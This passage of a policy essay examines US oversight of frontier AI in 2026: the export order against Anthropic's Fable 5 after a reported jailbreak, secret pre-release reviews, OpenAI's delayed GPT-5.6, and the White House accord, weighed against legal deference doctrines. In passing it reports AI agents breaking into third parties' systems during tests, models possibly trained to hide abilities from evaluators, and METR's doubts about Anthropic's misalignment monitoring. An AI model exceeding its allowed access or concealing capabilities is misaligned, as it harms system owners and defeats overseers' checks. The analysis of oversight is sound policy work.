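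Officials had a chance to object to the release. Anthropic told them the date several times, and a source close to the company said they raised no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company goes further and claims that the government explicitly approved the release. An official complained in the same article that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know, but it had announced the risk publicly, so the officials who let the launch go ahead could have known too.

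This process was better than the one Anthropic used to choose its partners in April. Before the public could use the model, outsiders, including two governments, tested its safeguards and tried to prove the company wrong about them. But Anthropic decided how much remaining risk was acceptable, and there is no sign that it consulted hospitals or other likely victims about that.

Anthropic responded less well to the unwelcome evidence. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so a fix was possible. Even if it thought the flaw was trivial, it could have offered a temporary measure on 12 June while an independent reviewer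 examined the report, though the 90-minute deadline left little time to arrange this.

### The government's letter

Lutnick named his legal powers. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he also mentioned a risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for thinking the restrictions were necessary. The public knows his wording only because reporters obtained the letter.

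The lack of stated reasons matters because other people supplied several. Most accounts point to the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports, citing a single source, a suspicion that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

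Each of these would call for a different remedy. A hole in Fable's safeguards would not justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who were deliberately given the version with fewer safeguards. Nor would an intruder among the Mythos users justify taking Fable from the public. And if the government needed time to secure its own systems, it was odd to issue an order that left parts of the National Security Agency without access to Mythos 5, as reported in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

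*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists twelve questions that four House members from both parties sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked what facts he had relied on, who had tested the model, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restrictions. A regulator with a settled procedure would have answered most of these questions in the order.

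Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, answered a few of these questions before a House committee in July. He said that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Fable had when Lutnick sent his letter, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

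Anthropic got a limited hearing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with senior officials by phone, but he faced a deadline, had not seen the details of the charge, and was answering to the same people who had brought it. Customers and foreign governments got no hearing.

### Foreigners, and the Americans who shared their loss

The order expressly excluded only foreign nationals, who could not vote against anyone responsible for it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had just received an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. A week before the order, the White House had issued a memorandum insisting that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing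 AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do exactly this to American allies.

Ely's idea of virtual representation helps explain what followed. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, Americans lost the models too, and they had ways to complain. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Members of Congress also wrote letters, and Legion sued. A programmer in Toronto benefited from these efforts, much as the Bank of the United States would have benefited from other landowners' resistance to a uniform land tax. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have affected American voters very little, and foreigners might have waited much longer to regain access.

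The partial easing on 26 June supports this reading. Once the government could restore access selectively, it began with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees also regained access, as did Anthropic's, because influential employers needed them. Foreign organisations had no one with similar influence who needed them to have access. A University of Surrey paper advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would at least give them a promise to hold the United States to.

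Some customers who lost access were not seriously harmed. Legion called its loss "existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, but it had used Fable for three days at most and could still use Anthropic's older models. Foreign organisations that were using Mythos to find security holes in important systems had a better complaint, because the order left them less able to protect themselves against the attacks that worried Washington.

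### Urgency and secrecy

The government's best defence is that hospitals and other possible victims had no say in the release and would have gained nothing from a three-month consultation. Because the model was a hosted service, officials could restore access if the pause proved to be a mistake, but a successful attack could not be undone.

The imaginary release from earlier brings the company and its customers $300 million over a year and might cost third parties $400 million. A three-day pause gives up about $2.5 million, so it is worth ordering if it has more than about a 1-in-160 chance of preventing the $400 million loss. An 18-day pause gives up about $15 million, which raises the threshold to about 1 in 27. Officials could reasonably order the shorter pause based on a worrying phone call, but they should have had to show someone better evidence to keep the model offline for 18 days.

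The case for secrecy has a similar limit. Details of a working jailbreak help attackers, and intelligence about China may have to stay classified. These are reasons to withhold the information from the public, but not from Anthropic or a judge. The House members had offered to attend a classified briefing, and Lutnick could have published the conditions for lifting the order without revealing anything about the flaw.

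### The earlier dispute with Anthropic

An order without stated reasons is more worrying when the government is already in conflict with the company it targets. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in their dispute over military use of the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order as proof that he had been right.

Other signs pointed to arbitrary treatment. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that ten days earlier the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials said they would leave other companies' models alone because none had reached the level of Mythos, but they published no measure of that level. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak, an improvement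 in Anthropic's attitude might be enough, though no company can test whether it meets that condition.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's label in two cases, neither of which was about the export order. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

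Some facts count against revenge as the main motive. One of Anthropic's largest investors raised the alarm, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI was by then also limiting a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

Officials had another reason to distrust Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency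 export controls before Fable came out. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these motives counted, and a written statement of reasons would have made this much easier to judge.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic got its models back online by installing the new filter and promising to work more closely with the government. It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work towards a voluntary industry standard. The new filter blocks customers' harmless programming requests more often.

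The agreement is not fully secure. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved users. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) is similarly cautious about the final terms. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit their models if they stay out of the government's voluntary review, which puts pressure on them to take part.

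The most useful result may be a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge whether the flaw was serious. The first criterion favours Anthropic's position, so the government would be wise to have its own testers check the scores.

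### What Anthropic wanted instead

Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic (2026) set out how this might work in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would review each developer's account of its risks.

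A government agency could step in if the required reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access. It could also step in if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also listed possible checks on the agency, which might have to go to court for each of these measures, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on these grounds, not on its own view of the risk.

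Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes the suspicion that Anthropic makes such proposals because strict rules would protect its lead. The thresholds weaken this charge because they exempt smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought Amodei's warnings had brought the order on the company. The warnings may have made officials more willing to act, but a company can consistently ask for a power that courts supervise and object to one that they don't. Transformer accepts that licensing may be necessary, but called the June order the worst version of it.

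Anthropic's proposal would have been awkward to apply in the June emergency. If the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, an independent evaluator, normally hired by the developer, would first have to accept a warning like Amazon's. Anthropic does suggest letting the agency act at once against imminent catastrophes, but its measures would lapse unless a court upheld them. Under that rule, the government might still have taken Fable offline on 12 June, but it would soon have had to show a judge its evidence. Developers could also challenge the agency's decisions in court. Anthropic proposes no such right for a hospital that wants a model withdrawn or a foreign user who wants one restored.

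## The US government's unpublished review of new models

Ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers show their most capable models to the government before releasing them, but did not require a licence. Officials finished the detailed rules in August and kept them secret, so outsiders know that the government reviews new models, but not which ones or what happens if a model does badly.

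### The June order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with models that are good at hacking. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

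The 30 days come before the release to those partners, who get the model before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September.

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. The final order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a biological virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes other possible gaps, such as a major developer declining to take part or 30 days being too short to find the risks.

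The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That is more than Anthropic offered them in April. Like most executive orders, though, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a hospital that gets no help cannot sue.

Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In ordinary rulemaking, an American agency usually publishes a draft and invites comments, and a court can later check whether it dealt with them properly. The process is slow, but outside groups such as hospital associations can take part without an invitation.

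### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

The government intervened before it had written any rules. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

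OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company did not name them. Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list. OpenAI wrote only, in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, that it had told the government who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have seen it the way Roytburg and Nolan did. According to TechCentral, he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

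The restriction lasted thirteen days. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

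OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plan because officials asked, two weeks after they had taken a competitor's models off the market. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm questions how voluntary a review can be when export controls may follow, and the Center for American Progress argues that the government now approves releases in practice. Their position is more convincing than the claim that the government was deferring to OpenAI, because even a polite request is a form of intervention when it comes from officials who have just shown that they can shut a product down.

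Fear was probably not OpenAI's only motive, because it had begun discussing the release with officials before the Fable order. Companies were also thinking further ahead. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the laboratories saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

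The delay was easy to justify. By the same arithmetic as for the Fable order, a thirteen-day wait is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1-in-37 chance of preventing a $400 million loss, and officials could reasonably believe the chance was that high for a model comparable to Mythos. But OpenAI had a valid complaint that the arrangement kept the model from people who defend computer systems. The 20 organisations could start looking for weaknesses in their own systems, while everyone else had to wait without knowing how to join them.

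The official's denial also leaves nobody clearly responsible. Suppose criminals later use a reviewed model to steal a hospital's records. The developer can say that the government tested the model and raised no objection, and the government can say that the company made the decision. The hospital cannot find out which of them knew about the danger.

### Who chooses the early users

In July CNBC reported that the government wanted more say over who gets early access to new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report as saying that lists of early-access partners will need explicit government approval. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, covering the same report, says only that approval "could" become a requirement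 and that a new government cybersecurity initiative, Gold Eagle, could handle the lists. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

Some government involvement would be an improvement, since an American bank that the government turns down can complain to its member of Congress. But the complaint will achieve little if the bank doesn't know the criteria. DW noted that officials did not reveal how or on what grounds they had vetted the more than 100 organisations they allowed to use Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic had not published its criteria in April either, so applicants knew no more than before.

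Foreign organisations may well be worse off. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes an administration that blocks allied countries from the most powerful models and criticises Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. The European Union spent months bargaining with Anthropic and eventually got something. Anthropic had more reason to keep talking than American officials do, because it wants foreign customers.

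### The framework since August

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the detailed framework, and the administration met it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The companies agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

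The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying what three sources told Axios, reports that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. Officials examine each model in a secure environment, and during the 30 days the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. If this is right, the review also restricts internal use, which is the hardest kind for outsiders to observe. That restriction would hinder a company that uses its newest model for its own research.

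The exemption for open models is harder to defend. Because nobody can recall published weights, a review before release matters most for open models, which the framework apparently leaves out. Officials may have reasoned that the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and would not submit their models to the NSA anyway. That reasoning is fair for Moonshot, but it does not justify exempting American companies that plan to publish their weights.

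Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 9 September, a coalition of more than two dozen groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump with the same request. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure.

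The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. That last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before their release. As of early December, there is no public sign that the White House has published the framework.

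At least one major release has gone through the review. Altman confirmed that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that the company rated as having a critical level of hacking ability. He said the process was not mandatory and added, "But we of course did it." He called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, but that reveals little about what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

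Even less is known about Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that, to get the export controls lifted in June, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the Commerce Department on future models. Officials therefore probably saw Fable 5.2 before its release, but neither they nor Anthropic appear to have confirmed this. A one-line notice that a model had completed the review would give attackers no useful information, and a hospital would at least know that officials had examined the model.

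### CAISSI, the government's small testing centre

CAISI, the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tested GPT-5.6, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Under the June order, the NSA sets the threshold for covered models and NIST is only one of the bodies the responsible agencies consult, so CAISSI's exact role in the new review is unclear.

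The centre is very small for the job. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

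Without the money for good testers of its own, a regulator has to rely on what developers know. CAISI needed OpenAI's engineers on hand to review GPT-5.6, and testing is getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that evaluators of AI agents have to examine every step an agent takes, because it can make a huge mistake along the way and still produce the right answer. There is still no standard process for evaluating agents this way.

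CAISI has also stopped publishing its results. In June officials told it to pause public reports while the administration implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, the Associated Press found the pause still in place. Senator Ted Budd had asked the White House in June to let the centre publish where possible. He cited its past work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including reports that helped American businesses decide what to avoid (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also valued the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre.

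Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs.

An agency can properly answer to an elected president, whom voters can hold responsible more easily than a laboratory director. The problem is the combination of informal supervision and unpublished results. Suppose CAISI finds that a model easily breaks into hospital networks, and the White House lets the release go ahead because it likes the company. If the finding were public, hospitals could ask why the release was allowed. As things stand, they would never learn of the finding. The same secrecy would hide a good result for a company that the White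 House dislikes, as it has disliked Anthropic.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, meet their staff every week, and may hope to work for them later. They seldom meet the people a decision might harm, who often belong to the scattered groups that Ackerman expected to organise badly.

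Capture can also help large companies against small ones. Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million in staff time and delay. This is 0.5% of the revenue from a model that earns $1 billion, but 25% of the revenue from one that earns $20 million. Most regulation has some effect like this, and a threshold that exempts weaker models reduces it.

Secrecy gives developers that officials have briefed a second advantage, because they can plan a launch around the review or keep a model just below the threshold. A developer that has never seen the rules has to guess. It might hold back a harmless model for a month, or release one that turns out to be covered and receive a letter from the Commerce Department. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) makes this criticism of the August preview, from which officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers. If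 the framework does exempt open models, some of those developers have less to fear than they think, but they can hardly rely on the exemption because they know of it only from a leak.

It is much less clear that the large companies have captured the government. In June officials restricted the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic against the companies' wishes, which a captured regulator would not normally do. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, which it would have little reason to do if it had captured the regulator. Trump's decision to weaken the order after Sacks objected is more consistent with capture. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight.

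A related danger, which seems to fit the events of 2026 more closely, is favouritism. In May, Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* discussed the policy analyst Neil Chilson's warning that informal, arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. The favoured companies can change from month to month. OpenAI waited thirteen days for a full launch, while Anthropic went more than two weeks without a model it had already been selling. Fable 5 may have been more dangerous, or OpenAI may have been on better terms with the White House. Nobody outside can check which explanation is right, and a small developer would be even less able than Anthropic to repair a bad relationship by flying its staff to Washington.

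On Ely's theory, Americans excluded from a decision can vote out a government that ignores them, but only if they know what it did. An administrator at an Ohio hospital can vote, and the order mentions rural hospitals, but she cannot tell whether the reviewers of GPT-6 Astra considered hospitals. An administrator at a hospital in Nairobi has neither a vote nor that information. The secret review may still protect both hospitals if the testers are good and their superiors listen, but the hospitals would then be relying on the government's goodwill, much as they had relied on Anthropic's.

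### The case for secrecy and for asking nicely

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to hide what it can do. Attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep quiet about it. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems makes those systems a target, so officials need to guard them closely.

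The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it tests, as schools do with exams and syllabuses. It could also publish the steps of the review, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to challenge a refusal. Whether to publish the exact threshold is less clear, because developers might aim just below it. But if they did so by making their models worse at hacking, that would achieve part of the government's aim.

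Voluntary review also has advantages that its critics underrate. Although Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, the administration was able to start testing GPT-5.6 within weeks of the order. Officials can learn what a useful review looks like before legislators set the details in law, and can change a clumsy procedure without a new statute. BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point, which seems fair. Even Zvi, who expected the government to handle review badly, thought a formal review limited to the leading laboratories' biggest models would be good and perhaps already necessary.

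The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on goodwill. It works while every leading developer wants to look cooperative, as OpenAI did with Astra, but officials have no agreed way to deal with one that refuses. They would have to let the release go ahead or use export controls again. The Atlantic Council recommends that the administration first create a clear public process, which it can do quickly, and that Congress then write one into law, because the next president could cancel anything that rests on an executive order.

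## The White House accord: self-policing with audits and board oversight

Under the June order, officials examine some new models in secret. On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration publicly announced a second arrangement, which leaves the checking to the companies. The leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI) and promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

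Under the accord, the government defers to a process, leaving deployment decisions to the developers, who promise to make them carefully. American law already defers to careful decision-makers in several ways, but each requires something the accord lacks. The promised audits could still uncover serious problems, though no one outside the companies takes part in them.

### Four layers and a few dates

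Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The list does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

The text takes up one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

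1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They should also keep the models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
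4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking responds to recent break-ins. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered third parties' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. The owners of those systems learned about the tests only afterwards.

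The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks already treated it as a success.

The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is softer, as companies only "will aim" to have it meet by the same date, according to the White House statement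 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The order of its other deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

### The business judgment rule

Courts have deferred to company directors since the nineteenth century under the business judgment rule. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would benefit the company. A shareholder who sues must rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal stake or were grossly negligent in gathering information. If the shareholder fails, the judge will almost never ask whether the decision was wise.

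*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows how much a board's decision-making process matters. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share, well above the market price. They decided in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without seeing any study of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the shareholders made money on the deal.

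Directors also have to make a good-faith effort to find out about serious dangers. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors, who had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let the case proceed. An AI company with a safety committee that regularly hears from auditors would be in a much better position than Blue Bell, so the accord's fourth layer partly repeats what prudent directors should already do.

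The rule makes sense because shareholders elect the directors and lose money if they choose badly. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using an AI assistant has no vote in choosing them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people its business materially affects. This formally includes the hospital, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors weighed those interests.

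### *Skidmore* deference

Courts also give weight to the opinions of government agencies. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights when they stayed on site in case of fire. The official in charge of federal wage law had published his view of when waiting counts as work. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the official's view did not bind the courts, but that its "power to persuade" depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how good his reasoning was and how consistent he had been.

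In Horwitz's terms this is hardly deference, since the judge still decides, but the approach could suit AI regulators well. A regulator could read a developer's safety report, give it more weight if the work was thorough and an outsider had checked it, and then make up its own mind. It should probably start more sceptical than Jackson did, because the wage official gained nothing from his answer, while a developer may gain billions from concluding that its model is safe.

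The accord sends the auditors' findings to the board, with no promise to publish them or show them to the government, so the audits may not reach anyone outside the company whom they could persuade. A company can withhold a bad audit, though it will presumably publish a good one.

### Management-based regulation

The accord most closely resembles management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) analysed. They distinguish three points at which a government can step in: it can tell companies what equipment to use, measure the harm they cause and set a limit, or make them study their own risks and write a plan for controlling them. The third is management-based regulation, and food safety rules often use it. A fish cannery, for example, must work out where contamination could get in, set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors.

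Coglianese and Lazer think this approach works best when companies differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all and when officials cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, because developers build their systems differently and nobody can judge a safeguard against engineered pandemics by waiting to see whether one occurs.

It is still regulation, however, because the government makes companies plan, and can inspect the plans and punish companies that ignore them. Coglianese and Lazer consider this necessary because a company's interests may differ from the public's. A factory saves money by wasting less of an expensive chemical, but may have less reason to deal with a cheap one that poisons the neighbours. Even compulsory planning can lose its effect. Bennear (2007) found that American plants in states with such laws cut their toxic releases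 more than plants elsewhere, but the difference faded after about six years.

| | Who decides | What earns deference | Who can check | What affected outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Company directors | Being informed, honest and free of conflicts | A court, if shareholders sue | No claim of their own |
| *Skidmore* | A court, after weighing an agency's view | Thorough, consistent reasoning | The court | A hearing, if they are parties to the case |
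| Management-based regulation | The regulated company | A serious plan that it follows | Government inspectors | Whatever the law provides |
| The accord | The AI developer | Controls, an internal team, audits and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | Nothing |

### A control can work and still be too weak

The internal team, the auditor and the board committee all check whether the company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls should achieve. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop 98% of requests for help with attacking hospital networks. The auditor sends 10,000 such requests and 200 get through. The filter has met its target, so the auditor approves it and the committee has nothing to fix. Nobody has to ask hospitals whether 200 is far too many, or whether they would accept it in exchange for a month's warning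 before the release.

Ely's virtual representation doesn't help the hospitals here, because the directors stand to lose less than the hospitals do. The companies could fairly easily have given outsiders a role, for example by letting a hospital association put questions to the auditor and get written answers from the committee. As it is, hospitals can only buy better security or lobby their own governments.

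The accord also treats every kind of release alike. It calls for companies to fix problems but does not require them to do so before launch. This omission matters most for open-weight releases, which Meta and Nvidia have both made.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence on what outside evaluators can achieve comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted another disclosure, that for eleven months the company had left its bioweapon filters off for conversations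 with its contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the accord's second layer should catch such a lapse within a week.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

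This is less reassuring than the agreement on "low" suggests, because limited capability protects people only until the next model or the one after it, while good safeguards might last longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic, but even an unused veto is a problem, because evaluators who want to be invited back know the company has it.

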